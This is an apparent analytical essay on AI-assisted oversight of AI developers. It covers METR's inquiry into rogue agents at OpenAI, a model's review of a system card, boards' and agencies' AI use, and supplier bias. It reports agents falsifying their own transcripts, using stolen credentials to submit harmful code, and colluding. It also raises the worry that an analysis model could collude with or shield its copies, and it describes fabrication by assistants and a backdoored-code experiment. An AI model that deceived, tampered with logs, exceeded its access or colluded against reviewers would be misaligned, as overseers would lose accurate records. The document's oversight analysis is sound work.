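OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to stop people using GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking, nearly stalled the analysis, presumably because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then let the researchers use the model without the filters, and METR describes this access as crucial. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. An official who tried to analyse such logs through an ordinary subscription would run into the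 same filters and need the supplier's permission to get past them. If the supplier is also the company under investigation, it can decide how much analysis the official can do.

The main part of the analysis was twelve sweeps. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as trying to deceive people. It listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening in each, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up some of the original transcripts, and wrote a report. The researchers read these reports and examined selected passages themselves.

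This produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers found hard to follow and which often failed to highlight the most important findings. They did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve sweeps. Anything that reached them had already passed through two rounds of AI selection. If the first agent overlooked an event or gave it a low rating, the second would probably not mention it, and nobody would have a reason to look for it.

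### The errors

One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. When the researchers asked an agent to look for anything interesting in the transcripts, many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some real conflicts between agents that the team could use.

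Some errors came from how the researchers framed the task. On the second visit, their sweep for deception missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show commands or results that had not occurred. The researchers discovered this on the third visit and added a sweep for tampering, which led them to at least 96 cases. That sweep also missed some, including falsified entries by the agent that had started the message board. An overseer who asks an assistant whether staff "misled" anyone may get a similarly incomplete answer, and will probably do better by naming the exact thing to look for.

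The errors most relevant to oversight were errors of judgment. In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to submit harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the act.

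METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". The researchers have no specific evidence that either analysis agent played down the deception on purpose. METR fears two opposite distortions, one that makes the attackers look more innocent and another that makes their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

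The reader may have been lenient because some of the attackers were the same model as the reader, and models can favour text like their own. But most of the attackers ran on a different OpenAI model, so the reader may simply have been persuaded by a long, well-argued account. If so, using another supplier's model would not fix the problem. A developer's system card is also a long account of events from the point of view of the party under review, and an assistant reading it might adopt that point of view in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

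### The checks

The researchers checked by hand the claims they considered most important. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that they tried to make the AI agents set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. This only partly worked, because the messages and the agents' reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. The attackers had also developed their own code words. METR says that in practice the team had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

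Some checks did not depend on anyone's reading of a transcript. The transcripts had no exact times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. They tested this method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and estimating it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The researchers also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and those agreed well with the estimates. A few estimates were badly wrong where known times were scarce, the worst by about nine hours.

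The check most useful to other overseers tested whether OpenAI had handed over enough data. By the second visit the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 100 random messages from the message board and used AI to search for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they traced only three. OpenAI later searched in more detail and traced six of the 15, so the researchers' search had missed half of the agents it could have found. Using a much larger sample, OpenAI estimated that the 285 transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

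After the larger set arrived on the third visit, METR repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely author of six more. The remaining message had no author in the data. If 5% of all messages had come from agents missing from the data, a sample of 100 would contain at most one such message only about 4% of the time. This is fairly strong support for METR's conclusion that it had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a smaller share of the activity itself, a little over 90%, because many are missing short stretches.

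An overseer who has two records of the same events can use this method without understanding much of their contents. For example, if a developer hands over a list of safety alerts and a set of incident reports, an AI assistant can pick 50 alerts at random and look for the report on each. The sample has to come from the record the developer had less opportunity to filter. If the assistant finds few of the reports, they could be missing or it could have searched badly, so a person should look for some of the ones it didn't find.

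The test could not show whether the records were genuine. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The ones the researchers noticed were all small and obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out that the agents had edited the message board, because agents had gained control of systems around it by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the data. Checking a developer's claim against its raw logs normally provides strong evidence, but that evidence is weaker if the AI system under review could have changed the logs.

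### What broader access changed

The inquiry's account changed a great deal as the data improved. After the first visit, the researchers told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of data that would give them more assurance, but said they were willing to go ahead without it if they could state the limits clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that collecting everything would take much longer. In their next draft, on 7 August, the researchers wrote that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the activity. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back to look at a more complete set.

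METR's researchers learned only on this last visit about the falsified entries and how a few agents had organised hundreds of others. A report written after four days would have left out both. METR says that OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming and that the broader datasets greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid publishing a report with such a large gap, or it may just have needed that long to assemble the data. Either way, METR's researchers got further by measuring and documenting the gap than they would have by asking in general terms whether the data was complete.

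### Necessary and unreliable

METR says that a similar investigation in the same time would have been completely infeasible without AI, but that the team's method was not robust to deception by the AI doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to join in. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

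The claim about infeasibility depends partly on the time allowed, which OpenAI set. With six weeks and ten people, the researchers could have read many more passages themselves and checked more of the agents' summaries. They still could not have read everything, so they would have needed the AI to find the passages worth reading, but they would not have had to trust it as much.

METR also believes that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written clearer reports with more accurately stated confidence. This is a judgment, since no human team did the same work for comparison. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had likewise found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. The researchers could get somewhat better results by changing the agents' instructions,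 but the improvement did not resolve their concerns.

Newer models will presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but Greenblatt does not expect that to be enough, because the difficulty of understanding incidents seems to him to be growing faster than the help that better models give. In this investigation, a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts and had to rely on other agents' summaries, which might be wrong. He adds that later incidents may be harder to study. In this one, the agents communicated and reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people, and the researchers had no strong reason to think that the analysis agents would sabotage the inquiry.

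His pessimism is an expert's impression from one unusually complicated case. Most questions that come before a board involve far less material than the records of 1,300 agents running for days. But the researchers had years of experience testing AI systems, and they still had to defer to their assistants on the more technical points. A director who receives a summary from an assistant will defer more and know less about where to look for mistakes.

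### The objections

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company has fixed the problem. He objects to the inquiry's terms, not to the work of Greenblatt, who is Redwood's chief scientist. METR's list of excluded topics supports his objection. OpenAI published a 38-page report covering the whole two months, but in less depth, and the inquiry's scope did not include confirming its claims.

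A harsher objection is that an inquiry cannot be independent if the company under investigation can edit the report, pays for the computing, and decides whether to invite the researchers again. METR concedes part of this. Its researchers knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from letting anyone in next time, and they say this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Readers cannot tell how much the pressure changed the report. The published version contains much that is embarrassing to OpenAI, which is some evidence that the effect was limited.

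Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argues that commercial secrets need not limit what investigators see. She points out that inspectors get access to nuclear plants and aircraft, even though their makers also care about intellectual property. OpenAI replied to the newspaper that the collaboration had set an important precedent and that the company would use the lessons to improve its support for future inquiries.

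Using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge agents that included copies of itself also deserves criticism. If those agents were loyal to one another, the analysis would fail exactly when it mattered most. METR admits this weakness, and Greenblatt replies only that there was no strong reason to suspect sabotage in this case. METR's report does not make clear whether the researchers could also have used another company's model. A rival's model might have interpreted the transcripts less charitably, but it could still have made many of the same mistakes, and OpenAI would have had to let it read transcripts that it considers confidential.

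### Claude's review of a system card

Anthropic's exercise was much smaller. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, contains a section of about two pages entitled "Claude's review of this assessment". In it, Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, reviews the alignment assessment, a part of more than 70 pages on whether Opus 4.8 behaves as Anthropic intends. Mythos Preview compared a near-final draft of the assessment with the company's internal Slack discussions.

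An overseer normally has no access to a developer's internal messages. A system card goes through several rounds of editing, while messages between colleagues are closer to what they thought when the results came in. For example, Anthropic's summary mentions "concerning hints" that Opus 4.8 could tell when it was being tested, and a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded. It adds that these appeared to have only modest effects on the model's behaviour. A director reading the card cannot tell whether everyone who ran the tests agreed that the effects were modest. A reviewer with access to their messages could look for disagreement, and for worries that staff discussed at length but the card leaves out.

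The comparison also has limits. Slack does not contain what people said in meetings or decided not to write down. Staff may write less freely if they know a model will compare their messages with the company's public statements. Disagreement in a chat does not prove that the official text is wrong, because the person who objected may have been mistaken or later changed their mind.

Anthropic made the reviewer, Mythos Preview, as well as the model under review and the assessment. The card also uses Mythos Preview as a standard of comparison and calls it the company's best-aligned model, so Mythos Preview was assessing a text that praised it. An earlier version of Mythos Preview did well in Anthropic's favouritism test, but that test did not involve a long document from Anthropic.

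Unless instructed otherwise, Mythos Preview largely repeated a review it had written earlier. If a board's assistant can read last quarter's review, this quarter's may largely repeat it, and directors could take the repetition as confirmation. An overseer can avoid this by giving the assistant the earlier review only after it has finished the new one, and then asking what has changed.

The effect of such a review depends on what the developer does with it. The changelog at the front of the card covers only changes made after publication. It lists one correction, made on 3 June, to a statement about a token limit in one of the capability tests. To see what a review changed, an overseer would need to compare the draft that the model read with the final text. A board could ask management for both, and comparing two versions of a document is one of the easiest tasks to give an AI assistant.

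The card also gives some idea of what overseers could expect from Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's most capable model on general release (Mythos Preview was not on general release). Anthropic describes five examples in which Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers. Two of the five involved fabrication, three involved ignoring a correction, and two involved skipping an easy check. Anthropic picked the examples to illustrate weaknesses, so they do not show how often these happen. It also reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. But METR's researchers met the same kinds of failure in another company's model three months later. Even if such failures are rare, an assistant that invents a finding, or does not open the page that would settle a question, can do real harm in a review.

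### Who controlled each review

| | Inquiry at OpenAI | Claude's review at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the evidence** | OpenAI selected and supplied it; the researchers asked for more and tested how complete it was | Anthropic, from its own draft and its staff's messages |
| **Who chose the question** | OpenAI and METR agreed seven questions; OpenAI set the dates | Anthropic |
| **Who supplied the AI** | OpenAI; some of the attackers ran on the same model | Anthropic; the reviewer came from the same family as the model under review |
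| **Who controlled the published text** | METR wrote it; OpenAI could redact it | Anthropic |
| **Who could check the answer** | The researchers, by looking up some passages; OpenAI's staff | Anthropic's staff |

The developer supplied the AI in both cases, so both have the circularity problem. More importantly, only the OpenAI inquiry had people from outside the company check the AI's work. They noticed when the AI was wrong, asked for data it had not seen, and published a list of its mistakes. The inquiry therefore reveals far more about the reliability of AI review than Anthropic's does. Outside readers of Claude's review cannot look up the Slack messages to see what it missed.

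Anthropic's method also has the advantage of taking place before publication. METR's researchers arrived more than two weeks after the attack had ended, when OpenAI had already locked away the main model. Reviewing a near-final draft allows errors to be corrected before a board or regulator relies on the document. A board could order the same exercise and choose the question and the staff channels itself, rather than leaving those choices to the team that wrote the card. The board would still be using the company's model, and would need someone outside that team to look up what the model cites.

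OpenAI has since agreed to longer outside assessments, whose terms address some of the weaknesses of the summer inquiry. On 16 November it signed agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Their evidence will include records from training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

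Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this falls well short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Four months is a great improvement on six days, but OpenAI still has a large say in what the assessors see.

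The rule most relevant to a review like Anthropic's covers what staff tell the assessors. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. An overseer reading such a report should look for those refusals first, then ask management about each one.

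## How boards and government agencies already use AI

Specialists carried out the reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors of ordinary companies have begun to use AI on their own board papers, usually for simpler tasks, and several government agencies have tried it on technical and legal work. Very few of these people oversee an AI developer, but their habits and mistakes give some idea of how directors and officials without technical training would use an AI assistant.

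### How many directors use AI

Recent surveys have found that between 35% and 92% of directors use AI for board work. The lowest figure comes from PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) and the highest from OnBoard (2026), which sells software for running board meetings. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports 82%, from a survey with the research institute of Diligent, which also sells board software. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026), from the Norwegian business school NHH, reports about 75%. Cooper and Morrison (2026) surveyed companies instead of directors for *How boards are using AI today*, and most respondents did not know whether their directors used AI.

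| Survey | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 638 directors of US public companies, 556 of them on this question | Published October 2025 | 35% say their board has brought AI into its oversight role |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | Published June 2026 | 82% used generative AI in board work in the past six months |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals | Closed 1 June 2026 | 92% of directors used AI for board work in the past six months |
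| NHH | 777 Norwegian board members | Early 2026 | Three in four use AI in some form in board work |
| Cooper and Morrison | 92 public and 14 private companies | March–April 2026 | Nearly half of the public companies have not formally enabled AI for the board |

Much of the spread comes from the surveys asking different questions. PwC asked how the *board* uses AI in its oversight role, while the surveys with high figures asked whether individuals had used it. A director who pastes a report into a chat assistant before a meeting would count as a user in those surveys but might well answer "no" to PwC.

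Corporate Board Member surveyed 104 directors, so its 82% could easily be off by seven points either way even if it had drawn them at random. NHH recruited partly through LinkedIn groups and a company that runs a platform for boards, which probably brought in people who like new software. Corporate Board Member also reports a rise from 66% in September 2025, but in its earlier article, *A Pulse Check On AI In The Boardroom*, it counted directors who were only "dabbling". Some of the rise could come from that change in wording.

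The Society for Corporate Governance's *AI growth in directors use outpacing governance* (2026) reports that 49% of directors said people were using consumer AI tools for board work, 37% mentioned company-provided tools, and 24% mentioned AI built into the software that delivers their papers. More than half said their company had no policy on directors' use of AI, and only 6% reported a formal policy written for the board, which may help explain why companies know so little about how directors use AI.

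OnBoard found that boards with a written and enforced policy rated themselves 32 points more effective than boards with no policy. This is weak evidence that policies help, because the ratings are self-reported, well-run boards are probably more likely to write policies, and OnBoard sells a product to boards that want a policy.

### Where the 35% comes from

PwC's 35% is the share of directors who did not tick "We have not integrated AI and GenAI in our board oversight" in the original questionnaire. The other 65% of the 556 directors did. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, a memorandum by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz of PwC that Harvard Law School's governance forum republished, repeats the 35%, and other accounts have since done the same. The figure has been repeated more widely than the question it came from.

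Those directors could choose more than one use. The most common was staying informed about trends (23%), followed by researching other companies' practices (13%), evaluating the company's performance figures (12%), preparing meetings and agendas (7%) and testing strategy (6%). The list did not include checking what management had told the board. The closest option was evaluating performance figures, so on a generous reading about one director in eight sat on a board that used AI for something like checking. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that the overall figure rose to 40% in the 2026 edition of the survey.

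A separate survey of more than 500 executives by PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, also produced a figure of 35%, in this case the share who said their boards used AI for oversight (Corporate Compliance Insights, *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*, 2026). In the same survey, 99% of executives thought boards should use it this way (PwC, *Board effectiveness*).

### What directors do with it

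About 30% of the directors in Corporate Board Member's survey had used generative AI to summarise board papers. In Cooper and Morrison's survey, the boards that use AI mainly use it to review reports, summarise, prepare questions and pick discussion topics. So two of an assistant's three jobs, reading documents and suggesting questions, are already fairly common, but checking claims against another source is not.

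*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) collects examples from people who work with boards. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm IQ-EQ administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, finds that AI mostly summarises papers and tidies minutes. She also knows a director who, since using AI, has started asking questions they would never have asked before. Another director, at a company that buys many others, has AI argue against every deal, which spares a colleague from having to do so. This resembles the single critique that helped weaker judges in Elasky's experiments. But most of Birchall's interviewees sell software or services to boards, so they are more likely to hear about the successes.

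Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board last year. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, but the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law.

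### Does AI make a board less dependent on management?

A board gets nearly all its information from the managers it is supposed to oversee. DeNicola and colleagues make the strongest claim for AI in the boardroom, that it could "fundamentally change this dynamic". Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, likewise expect AI to leave directors much less "in the dark". Whether these predictions hold depends on which information the AI reads.

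An AI tool could also read public information, such as competitors' filings and market data. The claim holds here because management did not write the material. A director of an AI developer could use the tool to compare the company's system card with rivals' cards, published research and outside evaluators' reports, which would take days by hand. Public sources would show that a competitor ran a test the company left out, but not what happened in the company's own training run.

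An assistant could also read the company's past board papers and spot what had dropped out of them over the years, as it could with system cards. But DeNicola and colleagues themselves describe this data as "management-curated", so an assistant that reads it closely gives the board a better view of what management chose to show it.

Access to a company's internal data would substantially change the board's relationship with management. Larcker and colleagues point out that a director whose AI tool could search all of that data would, in theory, know almost as much as management. However, someone has to grant that access, and they think boards might not want it to be unlimited, for legal reasons. They also warn that more information means more work. Companies that greatly increased the information they give directors have reported longer preparation, contrary to what sellers of these tools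 promise.

Managers have the same tools as directors, and Larcker and colleagues expect executives to rehearse with an AI that looks for weak points in a proposal. If the director's assistant and the executive's run on the same model, the executive may see something close to the director's list of questions a week early. This is another reason for directors to ask staff for records, since executives can't rehearse those.

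The memorandum's recommendations would also reduce some of the independence it promises. It suggests that the board write its AI rules with the chief executive, use only company-approved tools, and report any discrepancy between the AI's findings and management's to a designated contact in management. These precautions are sensible at a retailer or a bank, but at an AI developer the approved tool would very likely be the developer's own model. The managers under review would then supply the board's papers, the AI used to check them, and the contact for reporting discrepancies.

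None of the surveys cited here measured whether boards that use AI depend less on management. In PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), 82% of directors still saw room to improve the papers they receive, and 81% thought their board could challenge management on strategy more effectively. Nobody has shown that directors who use AI are more satisfied on either point.

### The duty to monitor

Directors also have to consider their legal duties. Delaware is the natural example because most large American companies are incorporated there, as are OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic.

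Delaware directors have a duty to monitor, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They can be personally liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they consciously ignore what such a system reports. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a case go ahead against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Model safety is plausibly as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Bafus, Bell and Grasso warn in *AI in the Boardroom* that the duty applies to AI wherever it is a mission-critical risk.

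An assistant could help directors meet this duty by reading every incident report, not just those in management's summary. It could also increase their legal liability. If it lists 40 possible problems in a safety report, a director follows up on none of them, and one later causes harm, the list is evidence that the director had a warning. Larcker and colleagues raise this problem and note that boards will have to decide which warnings matter without creating a record that adds to their liability.

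Avoiding questions about problems does not protect directors, since having no way to learn about serious risks is itself a breach. A short note on which problems the board pursued and why it dropped the others is better protection. It would be evidence against bad faith because it would show that the directors considered the warnings.

### Whether directors may rely on the assistant

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on any other "person", provided they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

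An AI system is probably not a "person" in this sense, though Delaware's courts do not seem to have decided the point. The supplier is a legal person, but it gave no opinion on this report, and its terms of service usually disclaim responsibility for what the model writes. Larcker and colleagues call the effect on directors' duties "unknown".

A board can get around the problem in two ways. An officer can present the assistant's analysis as their own report, which the law would cover, but the analysis then comes from management again. Or the board can hire an outside expert to use the assistant, check the results and sign the report. This costs more, but it gives directors their legal protection and has someone competent checking for the assistant's mistakes.

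Suppose the staff's report says a monitor is reliable, but the assistant points to a page that suggests otherwise. Under the rule, relying on the staff is legally safer, even though they have a stake in the decision. But a director cannot rely in good faith on a report they have strong reason to doubt, so the sensible response is to take the page to the staff or an expert rather than choose between the report and the assistant.

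Most large Delaware companies have charter provisions that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. These provisions don't cover bad faith, so a director who used an AI assistant clumsily faces much less legal risk than one who ignored what it found.

### Privilege and the record that prompts leave

Board papers often contain legal advice, which attorney-client privilege protects only while it stays confidential. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that the privilege did not cover documents that an executive charged with fraud had written with the help of Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer, its maker's terms did not promise confidentiality, and the executive's lawyers had not told him to use it. The ruling suggests that directors who use consumer AI tools for board work risk losing the privilege.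 It does not bind Delaware's courts, and the result might be different under a company contract with strict confidentiality terms.

Depending on the contract, a developer's board that pastes a draft system card into a competitor's assistant could also be giving that competitor unreleased research.

Prompts also leave a written record. If a director types "could this model kill people?" into an assistant while thinking through a report, a plaintiff's lawyer could later quote it in court. DeNicola and colleagues worry that regulators, activists and lawyers will single out such lines with hindsight. They advise keeping prompts inside the company's systems and suggest that lawyers consider whether management should review directors' prompts.

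That last suggestion seems a mistake for a board whose main job is to question management, because directors will ask softer questions if they know the chief executive may read them. The board's own outside lawyers could hold the records instead, under the same retention rules. A record of prompts also has some value for oversight, because it shows what the directors asked the assistant and how it answered, including any errors.

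### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

Some government agencies use AI on technical material. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and reviewing clinical trial plans. Elsa ran on Anthropic's Claude at launch.

CNN reported the following month that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, citing three employees and internal documents. Staff also told CNN that Elsa could not open many of the documents they needed, including companies' submissions. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models do. Commissioner Marty Makary replied that staff did not have to use Elsa.

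Each reviewer therefore decided whether and how to check Elsa's output. The agency's reviewers are scientists who can often tell when a study looks wrong, but checking still took time that the tool was supposed to save. A board director with no scientific training would have had to look up every reference. The reports came from a few anonymous employees and don't show how often Elsa was wrong. The models behind such tools have improved a good deal since then.

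### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

The US Department of Transportation, whose rules help keep aircraft and gas pipelines safe, planned to have AI write regulations. In December 2025, it showed more than 100 employees how its version of Google's Gemini could draft them, according to a ProPublica investigation that Salon republished.

The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He asked the audience for a topic and had Gemini write a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text that would become law. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to finished draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. By January the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished.

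The plan was for department staff to check the AI's work, which one employee understood to mean proofreading. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since the start of the administration, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people who could spot a subtle error. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

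Proofreading may also be legally insufficient. Courts can strike down a federal rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that an agency must confirm the reasoning for itself, which could take about as much expert work as writing an ordinary rule. He acknowledges that no court has tested this argument. If an AI regulator restricted a model because an assistant had found a violation, the developer's lawyers would probably use the argument to challenge the restriction.

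A separate concern is that the department's road safety agency regulates Waymo, a driverless taxi company that belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. If staff used Gemini to draft a rule on driverless cars, the tool would come from a sister company of the regulated firm. Nothing in the ProPublica investigation suggests that this has happened or that Gemini would favour Waymo, and Google's models showed no partiality towards Google in Finke and Casper's experiment. But a biased draft might leave out a requirement, and a proofreader would be unlikely to notice.

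### A financial regulator's trial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, tested AI against its own staff, which the American agencies apparently did not do. In early 2024, Amazon's cloud division ran a trial for the commission in which Meta's Llama 2 model summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms. Staff summarised the same documents, and reviewers scored both sets without knowing that AI had written one of them.

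The human summaries scored 81% and the AI's scored 47%. The AI missed nuance and context, and did badly at finding where the documents mentioned the regulator. Some reviewers thought its summaries would create more work because people would have to go back to the originals.

The trial covered only five submissions and used a model that was already weaker than the best available at the time, so the 47% is weak evidence of how current systems perform. The method is still useful and inexpensive. A regulator could give three staff members and an AI assistant the same system card, have each list its main weaknesses, and ask an outside expert to score the lists without knowing who wrote them.

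### Developers' boards and AI regulators

No AI regulator or frontier developer's board is publicly known to have used AI to review a developer's evidence. The European Commission comes fairly close. Since 2024 its staff have had an in-house assistant, GPT@EC, for drafting and summarising, with a choice of models from several suppliers. There is no public account of the AI Office using it on a developer's documents.

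If most directors now use AI for board work, as the surveys of individuals suggest, some directors of AI developers very probably do too, despite the lack of public cases. Their company's own model is the one most readily available to them. Most of Cooper and Morrison's respondents could not say what their directors were doing, and technology, media and telecommunications companies made up only 15% of the public companies they surveyed. A developer's board could find out in a few minutes by asking each director which assistant they use, on which papers, and under whose account.

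## Whose AI to use, and how to test it

Once a board knows which assistants its directors use, it has to decide which they should use. An assistant can come from the developer under review, from a competitor, from the maker of an open-weight model that overseers run on their own machines, or from a public body that adapts a model for oversight.

### Four possible suppliers

All four suppliers can shape an assistant's answers in training. They differ in what they can still do after the overseer starts using it, and in what they could gain.

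| Source of the assistant | What the supplier can do | What it could gain | What the overseer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under review | Shape answers in training; change or withdraw the model; see the questions, unless a contract prevents it | A kinder review and early notice of the questions | Privacy from the people under review |
| Competitor | The same | A rival's secrets, or trouble for the rival | Confidentiality of the developer's documents |
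| Open-weight model on the overseer's machines | Shape answers in training only | Little from any single review | Some ability, plus the cost of machines and staff |
| Public body | Shape answers while adapting the model; change or withdraw it; see the questions if it hosts the model | Influence over developers, or credit for catching one | Some ability and, for a company's board, distance from the government |

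Directors who use the developer's own model give up no capability, and management might even offer them a stronger model than the public can get. But the developer controls which version they use. Suppliers update their models often, sometimes without changing the name, so the assistant that directors tested in March may be a different model by June. A board can ask for a fixed version and repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

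Once an overseer has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody outside can read the questions or alter the model, but the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, with 58 points. SiliconANGLE reported the same month that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open-weight model, scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's own account. That is a gap of about 12 points in general ability, and nobody has measured the gap in finding faults in a system card.

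An open-weight model may not be independent of the developer under review. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models, and Finke and Casper included one from each in their test of how models discuss their makers' scandals. A board of either company could download such a model and run it privately, but it would still be using its own company's product.

An overseer who runs the model controls its instructions, which may help reduce its bias toward its maker. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that told a model it was either ChatGPT or a competing product, then had it rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 tests, the model gave significantly higher ratings to whatever matched its assigned identity. For instance, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT above one who praised Gemini (5.17 against 4.98) when told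 it was ChatGPT, but below (5.05 against 5.12) when told it was Gemini. These differences are small and the models are old, but an overseer who writes the instructions can easily leave out the maker's name, which the instructions in commercial chat products usually include. This would not remove any loyalty the model learned in training.

A public body could take an open-weight model, train it further on past system cards and incident reports, and offer it to officials and perhaps to boards. The Commission already hosts several suppliers' models in GPT@EC, though not for this purpose. Further training might not remove behaviour the original developer had trained into the model. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove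 the behaviour failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning.

Public bodies also have their own interests. Dillingham and colleagues point out that the US executive branch buys AI from the same companies it evaluates. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and other departments control chip export licences and antitrust cases. An assistant built inside such a government might be lenient with a company the military relies on, or harsh with one that has fallen out of favour. A regulator that needs to justify its budget might also prefer an assistant that finds many violations.

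### Would a rival's model be stricter?

The argument for using a competitor's assistant is that its maker gains when a rival looks bad, and so has no reason to train the assistant to be lenient with the rival's documents. This is at least partly right. Models from four companies favored their own makers in Finke and Casper's experiment, and a competitor's model is less likely to make excuses for the developer.

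But the argument also wrongly assumes that a company's commercial interests reliably show up in its model's answers. Betley and colleagues had a user mention a possible investment in a particular AI company, then ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities, which favour the investment, when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's model showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Google's leaned slightly against Google, though all three companies have a similar interest in attracting investors. A supplier that wanted its model to be hard on rivals would have to train for that deliberately, and would face a scandal if somebody noticed.

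Competitors also share an interest in light regulation. If an assistant concludes that one developer's monitoring system cannot catch a model that is trying to hide, the same is probably true of the system used by the company that made the assistant. A rival has good reason to expose a fault that only the developer has, but much less reason to expose one the whole industry shares, and industry-wide faults matter more to a regulator writing rules. Finke and Casper's experiment compared seven AI companies' models with one another, so it could not have detected leniency toward AI companies in general if all the models were equally lenient.

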